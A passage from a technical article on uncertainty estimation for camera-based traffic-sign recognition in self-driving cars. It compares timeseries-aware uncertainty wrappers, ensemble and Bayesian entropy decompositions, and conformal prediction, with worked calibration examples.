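The minimum has a better justification. In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) consider a car that brakes as soon as one frame shows an obstacle within a certain distance. The car hits the obstacle only if every frame fails, and the probability of that cannot exceed the failure probability of any single frame. The lowest of these probabilities is therefore an upper bound, however the errors depend on one another. The bound is exact in the worst case, when all the other frames fail whenever the most reliable one does.

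However, a wrapper's bounds are only estimates, and some may be too low. Choosing the lowest bound makes the car more likely to rely on one of these. If ten frames fall into ten different leaves, each with a bound at 99.9 percent confidence, the probability that at least one bound is too low can be as high as 1 percent. Vaicenavicius and colleagues avoid this by choosing the frame in advance, for example the last one before the car must brake. They also allow an average over the frames, which is never lower than the minimum.

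The minimum is also valid only if one correct frame is enough. If the car takes a majority vote over the three frames in the table, the first two could both miss the sign in 4 percent of approaches. The vote would then be wrong in at least 4 percent of approaches, twice the minimum.

The maximum is usually too cautious. Further frames can never lower it, so one blurred frame at the start keeps the estimate high even if nine clear ones follow. It is also not a guaranteed bound for a majority vote. Suppose each of three frames is wrong in 10 percent of approaches, and errors always affect exactly two frames at a time, with each of the three possible pairs wrong in 5 percent of approaches. The vote is then wrong 15 percent of the time. But this example requires that the three frames are never all wrong at once, which is unlikely when they come through the same lens.

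### How the timeseries-aware wrapper works

Groß and colleagues replace these rules with a second decision tree that estimates the error probability of the vote. They call the result a *timeseries-aware uncertainty wrapper*. The ordinary wrapper first processes each frame on its own. A buffer then stores the model's output, the bound and the quality factors for that frame. The wrapper clears the buffer when the tracking component detects a new sign.

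After each frame, the program takes the most frequent output in the buffer as the combined answer. If two or more outputs are tied, the program chooses the most recent output of the model. It then computes four additional quality factors:

- the *agreement ratio*, which is the share of frames whose output matches the combined answer
- the *length* of the series so far
- the number of *distinct outputs*
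- the *cumulative certainty*, which is the sum of 1 − *u* over the frames that match the combined answer, where *u* is the bound for each frame

For example, five frames of a speed-limit sign might give the following values:

| Frame | Output | Bound | Combined answer | Agreement ratio | Distinct outputs | Cumulative certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 20% | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 50 | 10% | 50 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.90 |
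| 3 | 50 | 8% | 50 | 0.67 | 2 | 1.82 |
| 4 | 80 | 5% | 50 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.82 |
| 5 | 50 | 2% | 50 | 0.6 | 3 | 2.80 |

The second tree uses these factors together with the ordinary ones, such as rain. The developers grow it on training data and compute a binomial bound for each leaf, as before, but they count the cases in which the combined answer was wrong. They don't have to assume anything about how errors within a series depend on one another, because the count already includes cases such as a dirty lens sometimes producing ten identical wrong outputs.

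The four factors cannot distinguish ten identical wrong outputs from ten identical right ones. In the leaves with the highest agreement, most of the remaining errors will therefore be persistent, caused by something that stays the same throughout the approach.

The wrapper also depends on the tracking component. If the tracker incorrectly matched a new speed-limit sign to the previous one, outputs for the old sign would outvote those for the new one. The study's data was already grouped by physical sign, so its bounds do not account for tracking errors.

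### What voting achieved

The study used the 1,307 German series and nine simulated defects described earlier. Within a series, the weather and most defects stayed the same, and only motion blur and artificial backlight could change from one image to the next.

Without voting, the model misclassified 7.89 percent of the test images. Voting reduced this to 5.57 percent on average over all ten positions in the series, and to 3.69 percent at the tenth. It made no difference at the first two positions, because two outputs either agree or tie, and the more recent one wins a tie. Part of the decline along the series comes from the sign getting larger as the car approaches, rather than from voting.

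These figures also indicate that the errors are correlated. If the model had made independent errors in 7.89 percent of images, the vote at the tenth image would be wrong only if at least five of the ten outputs were wrong, which would happen in less than 0.06 percent of approaches. The observed rate was more than sixty times as high. But the correlation cannot have been perfect, because voting changes nothing if all the outputs in a series are right or wrong together.

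The spacing of the images affects how much voting helps. In *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) recorded the signs at 25 frames per second. A car passing slowly could produce up to 250 images of one sign, with neighbouring images nearly identical, so they kept 30 evenly spaced images per sign. Ten images in the study therefore cover between roughly 0.4 and 3 seconds of driving. Ten consecutive frames would always cover only 0.4 seconds, so a car that voted over them would probably gain less.

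### Six ways to estimate the uncertainty

Groß and colleagues calibrated both trees at 99.9 percent confidence and compared six variants on the test series. Lower values are better for both the Brier score and overconfidence.

| Output | Uncertainty estimate | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | Ordinary wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
| Vote | Ordinary wrapper, current image only | 0.0498 | 0.000039 |
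| Vote | Product | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Vote | Maximum | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote | Minimum | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Vote | Timeseries-aware wrapper | 0.0356 | 0 |

The timeseries-aware wrapper had the best Brier score, 26 percent lower than that of the minimum. The maximum overestimated uncertainty so much that it scored worse than a constant estimate of 5.57 percent, which would have scored 0.0526.

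The product had a slightly better Brier score than the ordinary wrapper's bound for the current image, but its overconfidence was more than 100 times as high. A developer who looked only at the Brier score would have preferred the more dangerous estimate. As with the soft trees, the product's exact overconfidence is uncertain because multiplying many bounds gives many distinct values. But the calibration plot, which sorts the estimates into tenths, also shows that the product was overconfident in almost every group.

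Using the ordinary bound for the vote also raised overconfidence, even though the vote was more accurate than the single outputs. This is possibly because outputs from earlier, blurred images can outvote the correct output from a clear current image. The ordinary tree would then assign a low bound because it uses only the current image.

Groß and colleagues also tested which of the four factors mattered. The agreement ratio alone lowered the Brier score from 0.0498 to 0.0370, and adding the cumulative certainty lowered it to 0.0356, as good as all four together. Length alone made no difference, but length and cumulative certainty together lowered the score to 0.0361, probably because dividing the cumulative certainty by the length gives almost the same information as the agreement ratio.

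### Does the lowest bound hold?

The timeseries-aware wrapper produced the bound of 0.72 percent for 65.9 percent of cases, used earlier as an example of correlated data. Its lowest bound was less than half the ordinary wrapper's and applied to nearly twice the share of cases. This would be the study's most useful result for a car that may rely on the camera only when the bound is below 1 percent.

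However, the calibration images come from only 392 signs, and 392 independent cases could not support a bound below 1.7 percent even with no errors. The published figures allow a closer estimate, which Groß and colleagues did not make.

The leaf with the lowest bound, 0.72 percent, must have contained errors. If its share of the calibration images matched its share of the cases in the study's results, it contained about 72,000 images, and with no errors its bound would have been about 0.01 percent. The actual bound implies that the vote was wrong for about 450 of these images, an observed error rate of 0.62 percent. With the same error rate in 392 independent cases, the bound would be about 3 percent.

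Between these extremes, the survey statisticians' rule of thumb gives an approximate number of independent cases for each degree of correlation. The table assumes that all 392 signs contributed equally to the leaf:

| Correlation between images of the same sign | Equivalent independent cases | Bound at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72,000 | 0.72% |
| 0.01 | 25,500 | 0.79% |
| 0.1 | 3,700 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 780 | 2.1% |
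| 1 | 392 | 3.0% |

The justified bound should lie between the first row and the last. The first row is too optimistic because the voting results show that errors within a series are strongly correlated. Voting adds to this correlation, since the votes at the ninth and tenth images share nine outputs. The last row is too pessimistic because each sign appears in 28 settings with different weather and light, and the model may misread a sign in fog but read it correctly on a clear day. But the correlation in this leaf could be higher than average. If the tree has already separated the images with fog and dirt, many of the remaining errors may come from the sign itself, for example because it is faded or half hidden, and these errors would recur in all 28 settings.

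The measured overconfidence of zero is some evidence for the bound. The error rate on the test data, which came from 392 other signs, did not exceed the bound in any leaf. The true error rate in the best leaf is therefore unlikely to be far above 0.72 percent. But the test images are correlated in the same way, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent images would. With a correlation of 0.1 and a true error rate of 0.8 percent, the leaf would have passed the test roughly three times out of ten. One successful test cannot establish that a bound would fail for only one calibration sample in 1,000.

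### Calibrating by sign

Counting the signs that produced the roughly 450 errors would largely settle the question. One sign contributes up to 280 images to the calibration data (ten in each of the 28 settings), so two signs could account for all of the errors. The justified bound would then be near 3 percent. If the errors were spread thinly over 200 signs, it would be close to the published 0.72 percent.

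If the developers instead drew one image per sign at random, about 258 of the 392 images would fall into the leaf. The bound would then be 2.6 percent with no errors, 3.5 percent with one and 4.3 percent with two. This method discards most of the data, and another random draw could give a different bound.

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, examine the same problem for conformal prediction, which gives a set of answers instead of an error bound. In their example, researchers test several children in each of several classrooms and then make a prediction for a child in a new classroom. Children in the same classroom may resemble one another, so the usual guarantee does not apply to the pooled data. It does apply if the researchers use one child per classroom, or use all the children but give every classroom the same total weight. In a simulation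 with 100 classrooms of five children, both methods came close to the intended 80 percent of correct predictions, but the results with one child per classroom varied almost twice as much from run to run.

A compromise is to repeatedly draw one case from each group and average the results. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) proposed this procedure but proved only that its error rate is at most twice the intended one. Lee and colleagues later proved that the error rate is at most the intended one, provided the group sizes follow the same pattern in the old and new groups. For a wrapper, repeated draws would make the estimated error rate more stable, but the evidence would still come from only 392 signs.

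These methods make a prediction for the first case from a new group. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends them to a new group from which a few cases are already available, similar to a car that has already captured several frames of a new sign. However, the method needs the correct answers for those cases, and the car does not know whether its earlier outputs were right. The buffer can be used without labels because it contains only outputs and quality factors.

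Even different signs are not fully independent in this dataset. Stallkamp and colleagues extracted them all from about ten hours of daytime video, recorded in three months of 2010 with one type of camera. The 392 calibration signs also belong to 43 classes, an average of only about nine per class. To support a bound of 0.72 percent with one image per sign, the developers would need at least 956 different signs in the leaf, and the vote would have to be right for every one.

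## Comparing wrappers with Bayesian, ensemble and conformal methods

Uncertainty wrappers, Bayesian and ensemble methods, and conformal prediction all produce numbers that engineers call "uncertainty", but the numbers mean different things. A wrapper uses circumstances such as rain or distance to bound the probability that a prediction is wrong. Bayesian and ensemble methods compute several predictions for the same image and measure how much they differ. Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers that is likely to contain the right one.

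### Several predictions for one image

Training a neural network adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Many other sets of weights would fit the training images about as well but give different outputs for unusual images. A *Bayesian neural network* therefore averages its predictions over a probability distribution of possible sets of weights. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network with millions of weights, so developers approximate it with a small sample of these sets.

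*Monte Carlo dropout* draws the sample from one trained network by running it several times on the same image and randomly switching off some of its units each time. The *Laplace approximation* also starts from one trained network, but draws sets of weights from a bell curve around the trained weights.

For a *deep ensemble*, developers train the same network design several times from different random starting weights. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), which uses ten such networks, explains that they settle on different solutions, so their outputs differ where the training data leave the answer open. The ensemble's prediction is the average over its *M* members:

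*p*(*y*) = (1/*M*) · Σ *p*ₘ(*y*),

where *p*ₘ(*y*) is the probability that member *m* assigns to the answer *y*. *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* (2020), a review for autonomous vehicles, already suggested ensembles as the new standard because they tended to outperform dropout in both accuracy and uncertainty estimates.

According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), an ensemble's training time and memory grow in proportion to its number of members. Dropout avoids this growth but still needs several runs per image. With ten runs per image and 25 images per second, a car's computer would have to run a network 250 times a second. A wrapper's decision tree adds only a few comparisons, although the wrapper's quality model may contain small networks.

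### Splitting the entropy

Developers usually summarise the predictions with *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a probability distribution spreads over the possible answers:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*y*) · log₂ *p*(*y*).

For a yes-or-no question such as "is there a stop sign?", entropy is 0 bits if one answer has a probability of 100 percent and 1 bit if each has a probability of 50 percent. If the probabilities are 90 and 10 percent, it is 0.47 bits.

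The entropy of the averaged prediction is the *total* uncertainty. Developers also compute the entropy of each member's prediction and average the results, which gives the *expected entropy*. The difference between the two is the *mutual information*:

total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information.

The expected entropy is the uncertainty that would remain if one knew which ensemble member was right, so developers treat it as aleatoric uncertainty, which more data would not remove. They treat the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty because it is zero when all members give the same prediction. Mutual information strictly requires random weights, as *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes, so developers treat the ensemble members as equally likely draws.

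The table shows four ensembles with two members each:

| Probability of a stop sign, by member | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

A sign at an odd angle might produce the predictions 0.9 and 0.1, and snow over the whole sign might produce 0.5 twice.

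Neither part is an error probability. In the first three rows, the averaged prediction is 0.5, so if the average were well calibrated, either answer would have an error probability of 50 percent, however the entropy is split. The average may also be badly calibrated. Suppose a sticker makes a stop sign look like an advertisement, and five members all assign 99 percent to "no stop sign". The total entropy is only 0.08 bits and the mutual information is zero, but the answer is wrong. To turn entropy into an error rate, developers would have to group labelled images by entropy and count the errors in each group, which is how a wrapper calibrates its leaves.

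### The onion layers and the two kinds of uncertainty

The wrapper's three sources, model fit, input quality and scope compliance, sort errors by where they arise. The division into aleatoric and epistemic sorts them by whether more data would help. Each layer can contain both kinds:

| Source | Epistemic example | Aleatoric example |
|---|---|---|
| Model fit | A clear picture of a sign at an angle that was rare in training | A clear picture of a speed limit that does not show which lane it applies to |
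| Input quality | Heavy rain, of which the training data contain few images | Snow over the whole face of the sign |
| Scope compliance | A French sign unlike any in the training data | A French sign covered with snow |

Uncertainty from model fit and scope compliance is mostly epistemic, and uncertainty from input quality is mostly aleatoric, but a developer who relied on this rule would make mistakes. If a model errs in heavy rain because its training data included little rain, the uncertainty is epistemic, and retraining could be cheaper than buying a better camera.

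Researchers disagree about whether some kinds of uncertainty are aleatoric or epistemic. The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* considers a model that is too simple for its task. Some researchers call its remaining error aleatoric because unlimited data would not remove it, while others call it epistemic because a more complex model would. The onion shell model classifies this error under model fit.

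The classification can also change with time. The same post describes a chatbot that can ask a follow-up question, which makes uncertainty that looked irreducible reducible. Similarly, when a car approaches a distant sign, the blur in the current picture is irreducible, but a sharper picture will be available half a second later. The post cites the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded that the classification depends on which uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce.

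The onion layers are often more useful for assigning work because they separate problems with the model from problems with the sensors or the permitted conditions of use, but they do not show whether collecting more images would be worth the expense.

### Benchmarks against deep ensembles

In 2021, Jöckel and Kläs compared uncertainty wrappers with deep ensembles under the imperfect conditions of real projects, such as a shortage of training data. According to Gerber and colleagues, Jöckel and Kläs concluded that wrappers are especially beneficial in such situations. This is probably because networks trained on few images tend to be overconfident, and every member of an ensemble learns from the same few images. A wrapper's bound includes the resulting errors because developers count them on separate calibration data.

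A later study of conformal prediction, by Jöckel and colleagues (2023), also included an in-model method as a baseline. The wrapper had the best reliability for single outputs.

Both studies come from the wrapper's developers, and reliability is the property that calibration data improve most directly. A fair test would let the ensemble use the same labelled images to correct its scores. Resolution would be more interesting to compare, because recalibration cannot add it. A wrapper with a rain sensor may have better resolution than an ensemble in rain, but the ensemble may do better when an error has a cause the developers did not list.

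Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) provide independent evidence on in-model methods in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They reimplemented nineteen methods and tested eighteen of them on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, with five runs each. They scored one task, telling wrong outputs from right ones, by the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one.

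Most methods, including deep ensembles and dropout, were within 0.014 of an ordinary network that used only its own scores. Two evidential deep learning methods did considerably better, but their networks were less accurate, so they lost this advantage when the task was to withhold uncertain answers. An ensemble may therefore add little to a single network's own scores for finding errors within the scope.

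The benchmark did not include the Fraunhofer wrapper. Mucsányi and colleagues also call their own software an "uncertainty wrapper", because it adds in-model methods to existing networks. *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification* (2024) describes a third kind, the *credal wrapper*, which turns an ensemble's predictions into a lower and an upper probability for each answer. If two members' probabilities for "stop sign" are 0.9 and 0.1, the range is 0.1 to 0.9. This range shows how far the members' predictions differ, but it doesn't measure how often the model is wrong.

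### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

The most influential criticism of the entropy split comes from Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They consider a learner that knows nothing about the probability of an answer. A common way to represent this is a uniform distribution over all probabilities between 0 and 1. The average entropy over these probabilities is 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.72 bits, which leaves only 0.28 bits of mutual information as the epistemic part, although one would expect that part to be as large as possible.

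Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the learner has narrowed the probability down to two possible values, 0 and 1. Such a learner already knows a lot, because a single observation would show which value is correct. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between predictions rather than ignorance.

Other researchers accept the calculation but not the conclusion. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement among plausible models, then a split between 0 and 1 should have the highest value. ICLR Blogposts describes the two definitions as equally well grounded. For a car, disagreement is a useful warning sign under either definition, but low disagreement does not prove that the model has seen enough data.

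Mutual information also depends on where the predictions lie. Two ensemble members that predict 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.03 bits, while two that predict 0.8 and 1.0, which are equally far apart, give 0.11. Wimmer and colleagues illustrate this with uniform distributions from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.45 to 0.85, for which they report 0.04 and 0.08 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.039 and 0.043, so the effect in their example is much smaller than they state.

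Wimmer and colleagues' further claim that mutual information need not grow when the probabilities spread out around the same average appears to be wrong. Spreading them out leaves the total entropy unchanged but lowers the expected entropy, because the entropy curve bends downwards everywhere. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so it must grow. Their example does not keep the average fixed.

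*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) responds to the criticism by measuring uncertainty separately for each possible answer, using different measures. One of these measures replaces entropy with variance. If *p* is a member's probability for an answer, the aleatoric part is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the members, and the epistemic part is the variance of *p* among them. If two members give 0.9 and 0.1, the aleatoric part is 0.09 and the epistemic part is 0.16. Shifting both predictions by the same amount no longer changes the epistemic part.

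*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts this split to avoid the problems of mutual information, but complete ignorance still scores lower than conflict. The variance is 0.083 for the uniform distribution, which represents ignorance, and 0.25 for a distribution divided equally between 0 and 1, which represents conflict.

### Does expected entropy measure noise?

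The aleatoric part has a more practical weakness, because developers compute it from the predictions of models that may have learned little. Wimmer and colleagues trained networks and other models on between 1 and 100 percent of the available data. The noise in the data was the same throughout, so the aleatoric estimate should not have started too high, but in three of four cases it did, then fell as the data grew. A developer who saw the early value might have stopped collecting images because the errors looked irreducible.

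The division of uncertainty into parts also depended on the method. In another experiment, the researchers trained models to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons. The Laplace approximation attributed almost all of the additional uncertainty to the epistemic part, as one would hope for unfamiliar shapes, while a deep ensemble of ten networks showed an increase in both parts. The Laplace approximation also reported about five times as much total uncertainty as the ensemble for the same images.

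When the researchers reduced images to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed but the epistemic part of the uncertainty mostly stayed very low. This is less damaging than they suggest, because epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data can reduce, and more images of that size might not have helped.

Wimmer and colleagues also doubt that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. Before any training, an ideal measure would put both total and epistemic uncertainty at their maximum. If both use the same scale, adding up would force aleatoric uncertainty to be zero, even though the data are noisy.

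Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, defend entropy-based measures but change their meaning. They define total uncertainty by comparing the predicting model with the true model that generated the data. The aleatoric part is then a property of the predicting model rather than of the world. Because the true model is unknown, they approximate it, and they derive nine measures by varying both the predicting model and the approximation.

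In experiments on familiar data, Schweighofer and colleagues found that uncertainty measures worked best when they matched the model that makes the prediction. If a car runs a single network and uses an ensemble only as a check, its developers should measure how far that network's predictions differ from the ensemble's. The usual split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty describes a model drawn at random from the ensemble, not the network the car runs. Schweighofer and colleagues concede that expected entropy is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

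### Do the two parts separate in practice?

Splitting uncertainty into parts is useful only if the parts can vary independently. Mucsányi and colleagues ranked the ImageNet photographs by each part and compared the two rankings, using a rank correlation that is 1 if they are identical. The correlation was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods to which they could apply the entropy split. On CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

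Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous photographs are rarer in the training data, so the networks learn less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45, although their estimate relies on the epistemic part of another decomposition.

The researchers had more success with two separate measurements. The *Mahalanobis method* measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. Its results were almost unrelated to disagreement among human labellers, which served as the standard for aleatoric uncertainty. When it was paired with an ordinary network's scores, the two had a correlation of only 0.15. The method was also the best at recognising corrupted photographs, but the researchers had tuned it on corruptions of the same strength, and its lead disappeared with stronger ones.

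The true uncertainties may rise together, so a high correlation does not by itself prove that the split has failed. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which each estimate must follow its own kind of uncertainty and not react when only the other kind changes. In the benchmark it cites, deep ensembles with the entropy split came closest, but no method fully met both requirements. *An Isotropic Approach* cites 2025 work by Tomov and colleagues in which epistemic estimates dropped to nearly random performance when the labels were truly ambiguous.

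*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ensemble with few members cannot produce certain combinations of expected entropy and mutual information, the two parts of total entropy. Suppose four of five members assign a probability of 0 to a stop sign and the fifth assigns 0.1. The average is 0.02, so the total entropy is 0.14 bits, made up of 0.09 bits of expected entropy and 0.05 bits of mutual information. For a yes-or-no question, no other five predictions with the same total entropy can give more mutual information.

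With 50 members, 49 could assign a probability of 0 and one a probability of 1. The average would again be 0.02 and the total entropy 0.14 bits, but all of that entropy would be mutual information. The limit affects only confident predictions, with an expected entropy of at most 1/*N* bits for *N* members (0.2 bits for five), but most predictions of a good sign recogniser are confident.

Christensen and colleagues also trained image-recognition networks with between 4 and 41 million weights. As the networks grew, their predictions became more confident, and the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20 percent for the largest. They argue that the arithmetical limit contributes to this decline but is not its only cause. Adding ensemble members raised the share. A supplier who replaces a camera network with a larger one may therefore see lower epistemic values even if the new network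 has learned nothing about unfamiliar signs.

### Replacing the two-way division

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) attributes much of the confusion to using two words for too many quantities. For example, researchers use "aleatoric" for noise in the training data, noise in the test data and the uncertainty that a model would retain after unlimited training. Expected entropy is only an estimate of the last, and it can be very inaccurate.

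One proposal defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. Suppose ignoring a stop sign causes a loss of 100 units and stopping needlessly causes a loss of 1. If the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to a stop sign, the expected loss is 10 for ignoring it and 0.9 for stopping. Stopping is the better action, so the uncertainty is 0.9. At a probability of 0.5, the expected loss of stopping falls to 0.5, so the uncertainty is lower even though the entropy has risen from 0.47 to 1 bit.

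This measure suits the car better than entropy does, but it still uses the model's own probabilities. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that an action can be optimal under these probabilities and poor in reality. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) addresses this with a bias term that compares the predictions with an external standard. The comparison requires labelled data, as a wrapper does.

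The entropy split is still widely used. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes it as standard for choosing which data to label, withholding uncertain answers and detecting unfamiliar inputs. These uses require only that a higher value usually indicates a more doubtful case. But a safety argument needs an error rate, which the split does not provide, however researchers settle the dispute over its meaning.

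### What in-model methods offer

An ensemble's most important advantage over a wrapper is that it can react to causes of error that nobody has listed or installed a sensor for. In the earlier example of low sun, the members may give different outputs if the training data contained few images taken in those conditions.

An ensemble also works on a single image, whereas SafeML needs a batch. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) therefore uses the variance among the ensemble members' outputs as a warning signal for whole driving systems.

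Another advantage is that mutual information can help choose which data to label. A carmaker could compute it for millions of unlabelled images from its fleet and send those with the highest values for labelling. Bickford Smith and colleagues consider mutual information useful for this, though not optimal, because it indicates how much one new label would reveal about the model's weights. A wrapper can show that the error rate is high in darkness, but not whether more night images would lower it.

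Some of these advantages are available without access to the model. *Responsible Model Deployment via Model-Agnostic Uncertainty Learning* presents the Risk Advisor, a separate learner that estimates the failure risk of an already trained black-box classifier and splits the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Like the wrapper, it works outside the model, but it outputs a risk score rather than an upper bound on the error probability at a stated confidence.

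The main weakness of ensembles is that their members share the same training data. If the labellers confused two kinds of sign, every member will learn the confusion and give the same wrong answer. A wrapper would count these errors if the labels in its calibration data are right.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled calibration data, as a wrapper does, but it gives a set of answers. In the usual version, *split* conformal prediction, developers train the model on one part of the data and calibrate on another. *PUNCC*, a paper on a software library for such methods, describes three steps, which can be illustrated with a component that reads speed-limit signs.

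The developers first choose a score that is high when the model's prediction fits the true answer badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to the true answer. If the sign shows 60 and the model assigns 70 percent to "60", the score is 0.3.

They then compute this score for every calibration image and sort the scores. Suppose they have 999 images and want the set to contain the right answer 95 percent of the time. They take the score at position 0.95 · (999 + 1) = 950 as their threshold. Suppose this score is 0.85.

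In the car, the program includes every answer whose score is at most 0.85, that is, every answer with a probability of at least 15 percent. If the model assigns 70 percent to "60", 20 percent to "50" and 6 percent to "80", the set is {60, 50}. If the picture is clear and the model assigns 99 percent to "60", the set is {60}.

The method assumes *exchangeability*, which means that all 1,000 scores, including the new one, come from the same conditions and their order does not matter. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the ranking, so it has a 95 percent probability of being among the lowest 950. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor and its scores are badly calibrated, but the sets then become large. As with the wrapper, a change in conditions or ten related pictures of one sign can invalidate the guarantee.

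### A set of answers or a bound on one answer

The wrapper keeps the model's answer and estimates how often it is wrong, whereas conformal prediction fixes the error rate in advance and enlarges the answer until it meets that rate. Jöckel and colleagues stress this difference when explaining why the wrapper is more reliable for single outputs, which conformal prediction was not designed to assess.

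The 5 percent limit on errors applies to all the sets together, so sets with one answer can be wrong more often. Suppose the program produces 800 single-answer sets and 200 larger ones in 1,000 images. If 48 of the single answers are wrong and two of the larger sets miss the right answer, the overall error rate is 50 in 1,000, or 5 percent. But a car that acts only on single answers would be wrong 6 percent of the time. Its developers could get a valid bound for single answers by making "the set contains one answer" a condition in the wrapper's tree and counting the errors in that leaf.

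The 95 percent is also an average over easy and hard conditions. If 90 percent of the images are taken in daylight and the sets contain the right answer for 99 percent of those, they need to contain it for only 59 percent of the night images to reach 95 percent overall. A single average error rate can hide poor performance in hard conditions in the same way.

Group-wise conformal prediction computes a separate threshold for each group of inputs, such as daylight and darkness. The sets then contain the right answer 95 percent of the time in both conditions, though they will be larger at night. The leaves of a wrapper's tree could serve as the groups. Jöckel and colleagues combined wrappers with conformal prediction and found that the size of the sets adapted better to the difficulty of the input than with the other approaches. The combination also came closer to the promised rate in particular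 conditions instead of only on average.

Groups remain averages, however. A group-wise method that lacks a factor for low sun has the same gap as a wrapper without it.

### Small calibration sets

Group-wise methods divide the calibration data into smaller portions, which exposes a less obvious difference between the two guarantees. The conformal rate of 95 percent is an average over all the calibration sets that the developers might have drawn. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single small set can give a rate well below that average. The paper was motivated by aircraft design, where engineers want separate error estimates for each region of an aircraft but have little data for some regions.

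With 99 calibration images, the threshold for 95 percent is the score at position 95. The true rate averages 95 percent across possible calibration sets, but it falls below 95 percent for about 44 percent of them and below 90 percent for about 2.5 percent. The developers have only one calibration set and can't tell which kind it is. A wrapper's bound at 99.9 percent confidence, by contrast, is too low for at most one calibration set in 1,000.

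Conformal prediction seems to need little data because its guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. With only 999 calibration images, it can guarantee that its prediction sets miss the right answer at most 0.1 percent of the time on average, but the true miss rate would exceed 0.1 percent for about 37 percent of the possible calibration sets. A wrapper needs 6,905 error-free images for a bound of 0.1 percent at 99.9 percent confidence.

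Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues therefore propose a guarantee for the individual predictor. Their method gives nearly the same result as the standard one for large calibration sets and remains informative for small ones. Such a guarantee makes the prediction sets larger. By the binomial calculation, the developers with 999 images would have to use roughly the score at position 970 instead of 950 to be 99.9 percent confident that the sets contain the right answer at least 95 percent of the time. With fewer than 135 images, even the highest score would not be enough. A wrapper also needs 135 images, all without error, for a bound of 5 percent, so conformal prediction loses its apparent advantage when it has to meet the same standard.

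### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what the rest of the system can use:

| Need | Suitable method | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on the error rate of the answer given | Uncertainty wrapper | Enough representative labelled cases in each leaf |
| A short list of possible answers | Conformal prediction, preferably group-wise | The system can act on a list |
| A warning about causes that nobody listed | Deep ensemble or dropout | Access to training or to the network |
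| A choice of images to label next | Mutual information of an ensemble | A ranking is enough |
| A sign that the input is unfamiliar | Distance from the training data, such as the Mahalanobis method | Developers claim no fixed detection rate |

A set of answers can be practical. If the set of possible speed limits is {60, 50}, the car can drive at 50. A set helps less with a missed stop sign, because a set that contains both "sign" and "no sign" only indicates that either is possible.

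Methods can also be used together. ICLR Blogposts describes recent systems that check whether an input is too far from the training data and separately assess the classifier's uncertainty. Either check can block the prediction. The wrapper similarly assesses scope and quality separately, but it combines the results into one number.

### Ensemble disagreement as a quality factor

A wrapper can use an ensemble's mutual information as a quality factor, just as it uses rain or darkness. The tree then sorts images by how much the members disagree, and the developers count the errors in each leaf. Mutual information only has to help separate right outputs from wrong ones, and the bound does not depend on whether it measures epistemic uncertainty.

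In the example of the forgotten low sun, one leaf contained 10,000 calibration images with 200 errors. Suppose the tree now splits this leaf by disagreement, at a threshold chosen on the training data. With invented counts, the result at 99.9 percent confidence might be:

| Leaf | Images | Errors | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
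| Members mostly agree | 8,500 | 70 | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Members disagree | 1,500 | 130 | 8.7% | 11% |

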